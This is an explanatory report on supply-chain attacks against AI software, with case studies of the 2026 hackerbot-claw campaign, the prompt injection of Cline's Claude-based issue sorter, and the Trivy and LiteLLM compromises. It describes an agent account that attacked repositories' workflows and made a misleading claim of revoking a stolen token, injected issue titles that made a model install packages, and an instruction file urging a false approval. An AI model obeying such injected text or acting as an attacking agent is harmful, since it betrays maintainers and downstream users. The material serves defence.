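# Supply-chain attacks on AI software and the role of trusted agents and automated workflows

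## How dependencies, registries, automated builds and agents work

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker alters a library, tool or update that an organisation gets from somebody else, and the organisation's own systems then install and run the harmful code. In 2020, for example, investigators found that attackers had tampered with the build process of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and that up to 18,000 customers had installed the resulting backdoor in a signed update. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library present on most Linux systems. A contributor had planted it after spending about two years winning the maintainer's trust.

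AI products are exposed in the same way because developers assemble them from libraries, tools, models and extensions that other people publish. Automated builds and AI agents now fetch and run much of this code without a person looking at it.

### From a list of packages to running code

A small company building an assistant to answer customers' questions might write it in Python and use a few existing packages: a web framework, a library that reads PDF files, and a model gateway, which passes requests to AI models from several providers. Each package is a dependency, which is software that a program needs and someone else publishes. Anything those packages need in turn is also a dependency. The packages come from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Larger organisations often run a package proxy, a server that fetches packages from public registries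 and keeps copies for internal use.

The developer's list usually gives ranges of versions, such as "3.1 or later", rather than exact ones, and the installer chooses a version from each range. This process is called dependency resolution. According to *Dependency Resolution*, part of the manual for Python's standard installer, pip, the installer takes the most recent version of the requested package, reads which packages that version needs, and repeats the process for each of them. If two choices are incompatible, pip goes back and tries an older version of one of them. In the manual's example, a user asks for an imaginary package called tea, and pip downloads eleven versions of cup, which the user did not request, while looking for a compatible one.

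A developer who chooses three packages may receive dozens, from publishers they have never heard of. By default, the package manager installs the newest acceptable version of each. A malicious release, a harmful version published under a name that users already trust or expect, can therefore enter new installations within minutes of publication if its version number falls within the accepted range.

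Pinning stops the installer from choosing versions automatically, because the developer records the exact version of every package in a lockfile. Schütze (2026), in *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks*, adds that a version number alone is not enough, because PyPI lets publishers add files to an existing release for 14 days. A stricter lockfile therefore also records a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file's contents change. The installer checks each file against its hash before running anything.

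Installing a package can run its code before anyone uses it, because many packages contain install scripts. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the user's machine. GitHub, which owns npm, said in July 2026 that attackers like install scripts because the scripts can steal credentials immediately, without waiting for an application to call the package. npm used to run these scripts automatically for every dependency, including indirect ones. It also started a compilation for packages that had build instructions but no install script, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). Version 12, which GitHub released in July 2026, does neither unless the project has approved the package, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Projects on older versions keep the old behaviour.

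Python's ready-built packages, called wheels, run no script at installation, but some packages come only as source code. pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* notes that the installer has to build these packages to learn what they depend on. Building runs the publisher's code, so pip may already have run code from a version it then rejects. No install-script setting protects an application once it loads a harmful package and calls it.

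### Build workflows and their secrets

When the developer saves a change to the company's code repository, a build workflow starts. This automated job, which engineers also call CI/CD, tests, builds or publishes the software. In GitHub's version, GitHub Actions, a temporary machine fetches the code, installs all the dependencies, runs the tests, packages the result and sends it to the server where customers will use it.

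The workflow needs secrets to do this: a key to the company's cloud account, perhaps a key to a model provider, and a publishing token if the company also releases packages. Code that runs in the same job can often read these secrets, including the install scripts and test tools of packages that nobody at the company chose. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in March that its secrets applied to a whole repository or organisation, which made them hard to use safely.

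Workflows have dependencies too, because they typically call ready-made steps, known as actions, from other people's repositories. A workflow file usually refers to an action by a tag such as "v4", and whoever controls the action's repository can move that tag to different code. Nesbitt (2026), in *GitHub Actions security in Python packages*, scanned the workflows behind PyPI's packages in May 2026 and found such movable references in about 86,000 repositories, 91% of those that used any third-party action. About 102,000 repositories had at least one workflow that set no limits on its own permissions. In repositories created before February 2023, such a workflow can change the code by default. These figures are upper bounds on what an attacker could use, since the scan covered only the workflow files and not protective settings elsewhere.

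Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request, normally from a fork, which is their own copy of the project. A pull request can start a workflow through either of two triggers. Under `pull_request`, the contributor's code runs with a read-only token and no secrets. Under `pull_request_target`, the project's own workflow runs with the project's secrets and a token that can usually write to the repository. GitHub built the second trigger for chores like labelling, and GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that it is safe as long as the workflow treats the contributor's files purely as data. But developers often want to test a contribution against a private resource, so they have the workflow fetch and run the contributor's version, which gives that code access to the project's secrets.

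Fiedler and Larson (2026), who work on security at the Python Software Foundation, write in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* that "the unsafe version is one line away from the safe one," so they do not blame carelessness. They describe the same danger in workflows that respond to comments. Some of these workflows fetch and run a contributor's code on request, and others paste a comment's text into a command, where part of that text can run as a command itself.

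GitHub has been closing these openings. Since June 2026, its standard action for fetching code has blocked the most common unsafe requests. It still misses some cases, including workflows triggered by comments and workflows that fetch the code in other ways (GitHub, 2026). GitHub also set December 2 as the date for disabling the `pull_request_target` trigger in public repositories unless the owner explicitly allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). The change does not apply to private repositories.

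Attackers could also exploit shared caches. Workflows store downloaded files in a cache to save time, and a workflow with few privileges could leave a harmful file there for the publishing workflow to load later. In June 2026, GitHub made the cache read-only for less trusted triggers.

### Who may publish, and what a signature proves

The model gateway on the developer's list has its own maintainers, who release it through a workflow much like the company's. Traditionally, that workflow holds a publishing token, a secret that lets anyone who has it publish new versions of the package. A thief can use a stolen token until the owner notices and revokes it.

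PyPI's *Introducing 'Trusted Publishers'* (April 2023) announced an alternative called trusted publishing, in which maintainers store no token. Instead, they tell the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity. The registry compares that statement with the maintainers' settings and, if they match, returns a credential. On PyPI the credential expires after 15 minutes.

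Most projects have not yet switched to trusted publishing. Nesbitt counted roughly 56,000 repositories that publish to PyPI with the standard GitHub action. In May 2026, about 22% of them used trusted publishing, and the other 44,000 or so still relied on a stored token. One of those was the database library sqlalchemy, which has 335 million downloads a month. GitHub plans to change npm around January 2027 so that tokens that skip two-factor login can no longer publish directly and can only submit a version for a person to approve.

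Trusted publishing removes a secret that an attacker could steal, but the workflow itself then serves as the credential. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for trusted publishing advises maintainers to protect the workflow as they would a token, since a weakness in it can be equivalent to a stolen token. An attacker's code running inside the publishing job can request a valid credential, just as any other step can.

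A provenance attestation, a signed record of which repository and workflow built a package, relies on the same identity check. PyPI (2024) began accepting attestations in November 2024. The workflow proves its identity to Sigstore, a public signing service, and receives a short-lived certificate. It then signs the package, and a public log records the signature. Anyone can then detect whether a file was changed after the build. Users can also notice when a new release comes from an unfamiliar workflow or has no attestation. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* (snarky.ca) argues that lockfiles should include attestation data so that users can spot these changes.

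An attestation records only a package's origin. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for attestations states that a valid attestation does not show whether the package should be trusted, or whether someone added harmful code before or during the build. An attacker who gets code into the legitimate workflow will obtain a valid attestation for the result.

### Where a coding agent comes in

The developer may also hand part of the work to a coding agent, an AI model that reads and edits files, runs commands and installs packages to complete a programming task. If the developer asks for spreadsheet support, the agent reads the project, including any file of instructions the team has written for agents. It then chooses a package it knows from training or finds through a web search. It runs the install command and the tests, and may try a different package if they fail. Everything described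 above, from version ranges to install scripts, still applies, but it may be that no person has seen the package's name.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, that agents treat installing a dependency as a routine step in the task rather than a security decision. They also note that models choosing packages sometimes invent plausible names, that the same invented names recur across models and prompts, and that an attacker can register such a name in advance.

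An agent's access depends on the account it runs under. When a developer starts an agent on a laptop, its commands run with the developer's own rights, so unless something restricts them they can read the same files, including saved cloud credentials and publishing tokens. Many agents can ask for approval before running a command, or work in a sandbox that blocks access to parts of the machine, but users can loosen both. Yang and colleagues find that people frequently give agents broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that tasks do not stall. Extensions expand what an agent can do. An MCP server gives it access to outside tools or data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and an agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task.

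Prompt injection makes all this more serious. It is text placed in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page or file as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. Yang and colleagues describe an agent booking a business trip. It searches for hotels and finds a blog post that promises a corporate discount through an outside service. It then downloads and runs the Python library that the post recommends, without anyone having broken into a system. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, similarly notes that harm can come from a combination of actions that the agent was individually allowed to take.

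Yang and colleagues see agents as sharply different from ordinary software, whose dependencies they say resolve to specific files before deployment. That describes a project with a hash-pinned lockfile. The files are less predictable when a project lets pip choose the newest version, and less predictable still when an agent also chooses which package to install.

### Why attackers choose AI software

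A model gateway needs a key for every provider it forwards requests to, and it often runs on systems that also hold database passwords and cloud credentials. Harmful code inside the gateway can read all of them. Frameworks for building agents carry a similar risk, because an agent that handles email, edits code and queries a database needs access to each.

AI software also changes quickly. Providers keep releasing models and gateways have to add support for them, so users have good reason to install the latest version soon. Installing releases quickly helps attackers, who, as GitHub notes, count on a malicious release spreading before anyone detects it.

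The cases recorded so far are consistent with this account but do not prove it. Nesbitt lists six compromises between December 2024 and May 2026 that began with weaknesses in workflows or stored tokens and ended with a malicious release on PyPI. Four of them hit AI software: the computer-vision library Ultralytics; LiteLLM, a model gateway; lightning, a framework for training neural networks; and, in a single campaign, mistralai and guardrails-ai. Six cases is a small sample, and the attackers used ordinary entry points that could have affected any Python project. AI software seems to differ mainly in offering attackers a bigger reward.

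### Four ways in

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 began in one or more of these ways:

- An attacker steals a publishing credential and uploads a harmful version directly. This happened to lightning in April 2026. Nesbitt found nothing wrong with its workflow; a long-lived token had leaked by some other route, and trusted publishing alone would have stopped the attack.
- A workflow trusts outside input. In the same month a stranger left a comment on a pull request to elementary-data, a package for monitoring data, and a workflow ran part of the comment as a command. The project's own release process published the malicious version ten minutes later.
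- Text misleads an agent. The attacker writes a web page, a package description or an instruction file, and the agent installs or runs something on the strength of it.
- The software that handles packages or data has a flaw. A package proxy or a program that loads datasets processes material from outside all day, and a mistake in its code can let that material take control of the machine.

Attackers also combine these methods. For instance, LiteLLM's publishing token leaked through a compromised security scanner, and the scanner's compromise began with a workflow that ran an outsider's code. According to GitHub, attackers usually then collect whatever credentials the first victim holds and use them to publish more malicious releases.

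A zero-day flaw is one that somebody exploits before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. An unpatched flaw is publicly known but still open on a given system, either because no fix exists or because nobody has installed it there. Updating promptly closes unpatched flaws that have a fix, but pinning delays fixes and malicious releases alike until somebody changes the pin. A stolen token involves neither kind of flaw, because the registry is working as designed when it accepts the token from whoever holds it. A workflow that runs strangers' code is a mistake in a project's own configuration, which the project has to correct even if all the software it uses is up to date.

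## Build workflows that act on strangers' input: hackerbot-claw and Cline, February 2026

Many public projects run workflows that respond automatically when a stranger opens an issue, comments or proposes a change. In February 2026, attackers exploited several of these workflows. An account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an AI agent, attacked the workflows of well-known projects, including the security scanner Trivy. In the same month, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, a widely used coding agent. The Cline project had been using an AI model to sort incoming issues, and text in an issue's title could make the model run commands.

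### Secrets and outside input in one job

GitHub withholds a project's secrets under the `pull_request` trigger because the workflow file comes from the proposed change, so an outsider controls it. The `pull_request_target` trigger does provide secrets, but it uses the workflow file from the project's default branch. This is dangerous when that workflow runs any of the outsider's code, even a test or a setup script.

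Branch and file names are also outside input, because the contributor chooses them. If a workflow pastes one of these names into a command, part of the name can run as code, just as the text of a comment can, even if the proposed change only adds a blank line.

GitHub Security Lab had already warned that combining the `pull_request_target` trigger with a contributor's code could compromise a repository, and the security company Socket notes that the risk had been public for years. GitHub tightened the trigger on December 8, 2025, shortly before the attacks. It now always takes the workflow file from the default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), so attackers can no longer use an outdated, vulnerable copy on another branch. The change did not protect projects whose current workflow ran outsiders' code.

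The stricter checkout action of June 2026 does address that case. GitHub scheduled the same protection for older versions of the action on July 16, but Socket notes that projects that pin the action to an exact version must upgrade it themselves.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

The account appeared on February 20, 2026. Its profile described an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, reports that the profile also described an index of 47 weakness patterns the agent looked for in public repositories. Pillar Security found that the profile was updated automatically with the results after each attempt.

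Sharma, writing for the security company StepSecurity, dates the scanning from February 21. Most of the known attacks came on February 27 and 28. Three Datadog employees, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, used GitHub's activity log to count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories between February 27 and March 2. The known targets were:

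| Repository | Outside input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy, a vulnerability scanner | Setup step in a pull request | Theft of a powerful access token |
| awesome-go, a list of software for the Go language | Checking program in a pull request | Theft of a token that could change the repository |
| Akri, a cloud-computing project | Script in a pull request, which a comment then started | Attacker's code ran |
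| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | File name | Attacker's code ran and pushed a harmless commit |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Branch name | Attacker's code probably ran |
| RustPython, a version of Python | Branch name | Part of the name ran, but the attack failed on an encoding error |
| ambient-code/platform | Instruction file for an AI reviewer | The model refused |
| Datadog's datadog-agent | Text of two issues, which an AI model sorted | The model refused |

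Sharma's post gives several totals for the successful attacks, ranging from four to six. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, confirmed that the attacker's code ran at Trivy, awesome-go and Akri. Datadog's own investigation adds a fourth, datadog-iac-scanner. The evidence for a successful attack on Microsoft's repository is indirect. A step that should take milliseconds lasted 2 minutes 38 seconds.

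The attack on awesome-go took six pull requests over 18 hours. The first four failed, and the last sent the workflow's token to the attacker's server. The attacker could have used the token to change code and merge pull requests in one of GitHub's most popular repositories, though Sharma reports that the repository remained intact.

At Datadog, the attacker's code also ran with a token that could write to the repository, but it only created a new branch with a harmless commit. Datadog requires a pull request for any change to the default branch, restricts who can alter release tags and stops workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The job had no access to critical secrets. An AI system that reviews contributions to Datadog's code raised an alert within a minute, and engineers merged a fix the same day.

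It is uncertain how independently hackerbot-claw acted. Sharma calls it an autonomous bot, while Cohen writes "autonomous or semi-autonomous". BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* reports that the attacker used OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to find and target victims. The claim about the Claude model comes from the account's own profile. The repeated, slightly varied attempts fit an agent that reads its errors and tries again, but a person using scripts could have left a similar record.

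### Who took Trivy's token

Aqua Security maintains Trivy, which thousands of organisations run in their build workflows to check software for known flaws. Since October 2025, the project had used a `pull_request_target` workflow that ran contributors' code where it could access a powerful token. BoostSecurity Labs' scanner flagged the weakness on November 29, three months before the attack.

Sharma attributes the theft to hackerbot-claw, which opened a pull request on February 28 and, in this account, was using the token within minutes. But Robert's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* reproduces the maintainers' audit log, which indicates an earlier theft. Somebody was already using the token at 12:01 UTC on February 27, about 15 hours before that pull request.

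BoostSecurity Labs found a more likely culprit, a throwaway account called MegaGame10418. The account had attacked the same workflow shortly after midnight on February 27 with code that searched the build machine's memory for secrets. The maintainers believe one attacker probably controlled both accounts, because details in the logs match. The published evidence does not show whether an AI agent took part in the first theft.

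The attacker used the access to publish tampered versions of Trivy's editor extension on February 27 and 28. Soon after midnight UTC on March 1, the attacker deleted the project's releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1, made the repository private, and put an empty one in its place. Build workflows that downloaded Trivy from GitHub's releases stopped working. The maintainers restored the repository that evening and found no changes to the source code.

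hackerbot-claw had left a message on February 28 claiming to have revoked the token for the project's own safety. That is hard to reconcile with the deletions, which somebody carried out with a compromised token about 20 hours later.

Aqua Security replaced credentials on March 1 but missed some. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attacker kept access and used it for a second, larger compromise of Trivy that month.

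### Cline's issue sorter

Cline is an open-source coding agent with a reported 5 million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. Anyone could start the workflow by opening an issue, and the model could run shell commands. The workflow pasted the issue's title directly into the model's instructions.

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes how an attacker could exploit this by using the title to give the model what looks like a routine setup instruction to install a package. The package's install script would then run on the build machine before the model could inspect it. Khan tried this in a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every test.

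The sorting job could not publish anything itself. It had read-only access to the code, and the only secret it could access directly was a key for Anthropic's models. But it shared a cache with the workflow that released Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could replace the legitimate files in the cache with harmful ones and wait for the release workflow to load them.

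That release workflow held publishing tokens for npm and two editor extension stores. Cline used these tokens for test versions, but they could also publish production versions. The extension stores tie a token to a publisher and npm ties it to a package, and Cline had used the same publisher and npm package for both kinds of release.

Khan reported the weakness to Cline on January 1, 2026, and tried three more times to reach the company. After Khan published the details on February 9, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, and believed they had finished. The next day, Khan forwarded an anonymous email whose sender claimed to hold working credentials. Cline replied that it had revoked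 them all.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used the remaining token to publish Cline 2.3.0 on npm. The only changes from the previous release were the version number and an added install script that installed OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated. The company found no unauthorised versions of its editor extensions.

Neither Khan nor Cline gives the number of installs. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports about 4,000 downloads, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly because it can run commands and keep running in the background. The security company Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low because the script did not start OpenClaw's background service.

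StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after publication. According to Likhith, a workflow had published earlier versions through trusted publishing, but a user account uploaded this one without a provenance attestation. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* notes that the long-lived token let the attacker bypass trusted publishing. A project that adopts trusted publishing therefore also has to disable its old tokens.

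### From the flaw to the unauthorised release

Somebody probably exploited the sorting workflow, stole the npm token through the shared cache and later published version 2.3.0 with it. Khan's tests prove that an attacker could make the model run their code, and Cline confirms that the attacker published with the token Cline had failed to revoke. Neither account includes a log of the theft.

Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly release workflow between January 31 and February 3. They matched the traces left by a public cache-attack tool that Khan had written. But Khan could not establish how the intruder got in, and writes only that the person who published 2.3.0 had "presumably" exploited the same issue.

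Bargury (2026, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*) found stronger evidence in public archives of GitHub activity. On January 28, 12 days before Khan's disclosure, an unknown account opened an issue in Cline's repository whose title contained a prompt injection. The title's wording followed that of tests Khan had run in a public copy of the repository, so the attacker probably learned of the flaw there.

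Bargury concludes with high confidence that this account stole the credentials and published the package. The archives establish that the account tried the injection. It is plausible, but still an inference, that the same person released version 2.3.0 almost three weeks later.

There is also weak evidence that the same attacker targeted Cline and Trivy. The account that targeted Cline had just attacked a test repository owned by the software company New Relic, and so had MegaGame10418. But other accounts attacked the repository too, and BoostSecurity Labs thinks it may have been a security-training exercise.

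### Which faults came from settings and which from the model

The attacker in the hackerbot-claw campaign described itself as an agent, while the attacker in the Cline case got in through one. hackerbot-claw's successful attacks all relied on unsafe settings or scripting errors that a human attacker could have exploited in the same way. An agent makes it easier to search many repositories for such flaws, but correcting them stops both human and automated attackers.

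Cline's workflow also had unsafe settings. Any user could start it, the model had shell access, and the job shared a cache with the release workflow. The remaining weakness was that language models are susceptible to prompt injection. Maintainers cannot remove that susceptibility, but they can limit what an injected prompt can make the model do.

Models sometimes recognise an injection. At ambient-code/platform, hackerbot-claw replaced the project's instruction file with one telling Claude to alter the documentation and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and warned the maintainers. Datadog's repository rules also held during the campaign, although Sharma concludes that Claude's detection was the only defence that did. The ambient-code workflow also barred the model from editing files, so Claude could not have changed the code even if it had obeyed. It could still have posted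 the false approval, because it had permission to comment.

An attacker can also keep trying. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6, then a recent model, and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5. When they wrote, more than 10,000 public workflows were using Anthropic's ready-made action for running Claude.

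They recommend designing workflows on the assumption that an injection will occasionally work. In their example, a workflow saves a pull request's title to a file, and the model is allowed only to read that file and write a category to a second one. A later step checks that the category is one of three permitted values before applying it as a label. Only this step receives the GitHub token, so a successful injection should cause nothing worse than a wrong label.

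Cline removed its AI sorting workflows and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing, and it tests that revoked credentials no longer work.

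## LiteLLM: an AI library compromised through a security scanner, March 2026

Aqua Security did not replace every exposed credential on March 1, which gave attackers a way back into its security scanner, Trivy. On March 19, a group called TeamPCP released tampered versions of Trivy that stole secrets from the build workflows running it. Five days later, the group used stolen credentials to publish two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a widely used model gateway, on PyPI. LiteLLM checked its code with Trivy, and the company believes its publishing credentials leaked during a scan.

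### Why LiteLLM holds so many keys

LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 model services in a single format, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. The program names a model, and LiteLLM translates the request for OpenAI, Anthropic or whichever company provides that model. Developers can use LiteLLM as a library inside one program or run it as a server that handles model requests for an organisation. Either way, it needs a key for every provider it calls.

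A thief can use those keys to run models at the owner's expense. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of roughly 3,000 internet-accessible LiteLLM servers. Almost one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication, so an outsider could have used them without tampering with any package.

Many people install LiteLLM only because another package depends on it. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 PyPI packages that list it as a dependency, and 88% of them accepted a range of versions that included the malicious releases. Those packages could have installed the harmful code, but the figure doesn't measure how many did.

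### TeamPCP's changes to Trivy

Projects that use GitHub Actions can run Trivy through a ready-made step called trivy-action. On March 19 at about 17:43 UTC, the attacker moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags to malicious code, along with all seven tags of a related step that installs the scanner. Any workflow that referred to either step by one of these tags then ran the attacker's code, even though nobody had edited the workflow.

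The attacker disguised the change by copying the author, date and message of each original commit. Aqua Security found inconsistencies that revealed the forgeries. Some commits were dated 2021 but built on code from March 2026, and they lacked the signatures GitHub had put on the originals.

The malicious code ran before the real scan, so users still saw the results they expected. On GitHub's build machines, it searched for secrets in the memory of the process running the job. On machines that companies ran themselves, it searched more than 50 file locations for passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address resembling Aqua's. If that failed, it could use a suitable GitHub token to upload the data to a new public repository in the victim's own account.

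The attacker also used a Trivy service account to publish a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4, which could reach users who did not use the GitHub steps. Aqua says it contained the attack about three hours after it began, but the altered trivy-action remained a risk until 05:40 UTC the next morning, almost 12 hours after the first change.

The attacker then got in again. On March 22, somebody published two more malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub, a registry for packaged applications, and made internal Aqua repositories public. Aqua, quoted by Trend Micro, explained that it had not replaced all its credentials at the same time after the February breach. An attacker with one working credential may therefore have been able to read the new ones.

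The code contained the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua acknowledges that the label could be a false flag, but considers the attribution to TeamPCP plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools. TeamPCP was already known for breaking into badly configured cloud systems to steal data and mine cryptocurrency. It is less clear whether its members also carried out the February theft from Trivy or got the access from someone else.

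### How LiteLLM's token leaked

LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three features of their build system, which ran on a service called CircleCI:

- All the steps shared one environment, so a scanning tool could reach secrets meant for publishing.
- The publishing credentials were long-lived and available to every step.
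- The security scan installed Trivy without fixing its version.

They believe that a compromised copy of Trivy ran during a scan and read the publishing credentials. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the scanning job had access to more than 230 settings and secrets, including PyPI credentials, cloud keys, production database addresses and keys for many model providers. Most of these were unnecessary for a vulnerability scan.

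Exactly how the attack spread from Trivy to LiteLLM remains uncertain. LiteLLM's scanning job installed Trivy through Aqua's Linux package channel. Boost Security examined a sample of the job's logs from March 19 to 24 and found that this channel had supplied the clean version, 0.69.3, every time. It also found no use of trivy-action in LiteLLM's GitHub workflows. This second finding conflicts with Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, which describes the token being stolen through a compromised GitHub action.

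Boost Security still considers Trivy the likely source. A developer or another job could have downloaded the malicious program directly from GitHub or used one of the malicious Docker images. But Boost Security could not determine on which machine or when the theft occurred, and LiteLLM's explanation does not include these details either. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the exposed token to Trivy but adds no evidence about how it was exposed.

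The evidence that TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM is stronger. On the morning of March 24, messages in the group's Telegram channel announced another large supply-chain attack and hinted at a project with more than 35,000 stars on GitHub. Adnan Khan, who had reported the flaw in Cline, saw the messages and alerted other researchers. The attacker later wrote "teampcp owns BerriAI" across repositories belonging to BerriAI, the company that makes LiteLLM.

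### One version ran on import, the other whenever Python started

The attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Neither had a matching release on GitHub. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker bypassed the project's build workflow and uploaded the files directly.

In version 1.82.7, the harmful code was in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway server. It ran only when a program imported that server module, not when the package was installed, so a developer who used only other parts of the library might never have triggered it.

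Version 1.82.8 kept that code and added a `.pth` file. Python reads such files every time it starts, normally to find out where else to look for modules, but they can also contain code for it to run. The harmful code could therefore run when a user started any Python program in that installation, even one that didn't use LiteLLM (HiddenLayer, *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, 2026).

Blocking install scripts would not have helped, because the installer only had to copy the startup file into place. PyPI's report describes the malware as running "on install", which is a simplification. It ran the next time Python started, which could be within seconds because many development tools start Python repeatedly. Python has an option that skips startup files, but users would have had to select it each time.

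Removing the package was also not enough once the malicious code had run, because the code could already have copied the machine's credentials and installed a separate program that remained after LiteLLM was gone.

### What the code stole and how it tried to spread

The code searched for SSH keys, which give access to remote machines, and for cloud credentials, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It also read the settings files where developers often keep model keys, and requested temporary credentials from the cloud provider's internal services. It encrypted the results and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, a lookalike address that did not belong to LiteLLM.

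The code then checked whether it was running in Kubernetes, a system that manages applications across a group of machines called a cluster. Applications in a cluster often receive a token that lets them communicate with the system controlling it. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the code tried to use any such token to read the secrets of every application in the cluster. The code also tried to start a highly privileged container on each machine, from which it could reach the machine's own files and install a backdoor.

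How far the attack spread would have depended on the token's permissions. A token limited to one application would not normally let its holder read the whole cluster's secrets or start privileged containers. If the token had broad permissions, a single installation of LiteLLM could have given the attacker control of every machine in the cluster.

The backdoor was designed to fetch more code from the attacker. Besides uninstalling LiteLLM, affected organisations therefore had to search their machines for the backdoor and replace every credential the package could have read.

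### A mistake in the malware gave it away

FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, discovered the attack because an engineer's laptop froze. The engineer was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. At 10:58 UTC, six minutes after the attacker published version 1.82.8, Cursor started an MCP server that needed LiteLLM, and the installer automatically fetched the newest version.

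The startup file launched a second Python process to steal credentials. Because Python reads that file every time it starts, the second process launched a third, and so on until the machine crashed. FutureSearch describes this as a bug in the malware, since an attacker trying to steal credentials quietly had no reason to crash the computer.

The engineer, who was not a security specialist, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help find out why the laptop had frozen. FutureSearch later published the conversation, which began as routine troubleshooting and ended with an analysis of the malware and a public warning. Claude Code helped trace the LiteLLM package, which an automated tool had installed without anyone deciding to use it.

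Without the bug, the attack might have lasted longer. Someone might still have noticed it, because users sent PyPI 13 reports and security companies regularly scan new releases.

The attacker tried to suppress the warning. By 12:49 UTC, somebody had taken control of Dholakia's GitHub account and used it to close the public report. Boost Security counted 293 spam comments on the page, which repeated eight phrases such as "Thanks, that helped!" Many came from accounts that were years old and appeared to belong to real developers, so the attacker had probably stolen access to them. At least 89 of the 123 accounts that posted the spam had also spammed the discussion of the Trivy attack, which is further evidence that the same attacker carried out both attacks.

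### Time online and number of downloads

The list below gives the main events of March 24, with approximate times measured from the upload of version 1.82.7 using the intervals in PyPI's report.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attacker uploads version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | The attacker uploads version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | FutureSearch's laptop installs version 1.82.8 |
| 11:48 | A researcher posts a public warning on GitHub |
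| About 12:00 | PyPI receives its first report |
| 12:49 | The attacker closes the GitHub warning |
| About 13:10 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted the malicious versions |

LiteLLM says the compromised versions were online for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch says 46 minutes. PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI operates the registry and carried out the quarantine. PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so the shorter figures would mean it responded before anyone had reported the problem. In its safety advice, LiteLLM uses a wider window and asks anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems.

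The download figures differ for the same reason. FutureSearch found about 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full period.

Neither number is a count of victims. A build workflow may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and a security company may download it for study. Some people who received version 1.82.7 never ran the harmful module. However, an organisation's package proxy might download a file once and pass it to many machines. The number of affected organisations could be far below 119,000, but the download count alone is not enough to determine it.

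Trend Micro cited a much larger number, 3.4 million downloads in a single day, to describe the possible damage. That was the package's ordinary daily traffic across all versions, so it is a poor measure of how many people received the malicious ones.

PyPI estimated how people install LiteLLM by comparing the 119,000 malicious downloads with the package's normal rate of 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or about 1,700 a minute. It concluded that 40 to 50% of installations had no fixed version and took the newest one.

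The March attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, because the image's build used fixed versions of its dependencies. It also did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service or anyone who installed the code directly from GitHub.

### Confirmed harm and the attackers' claims

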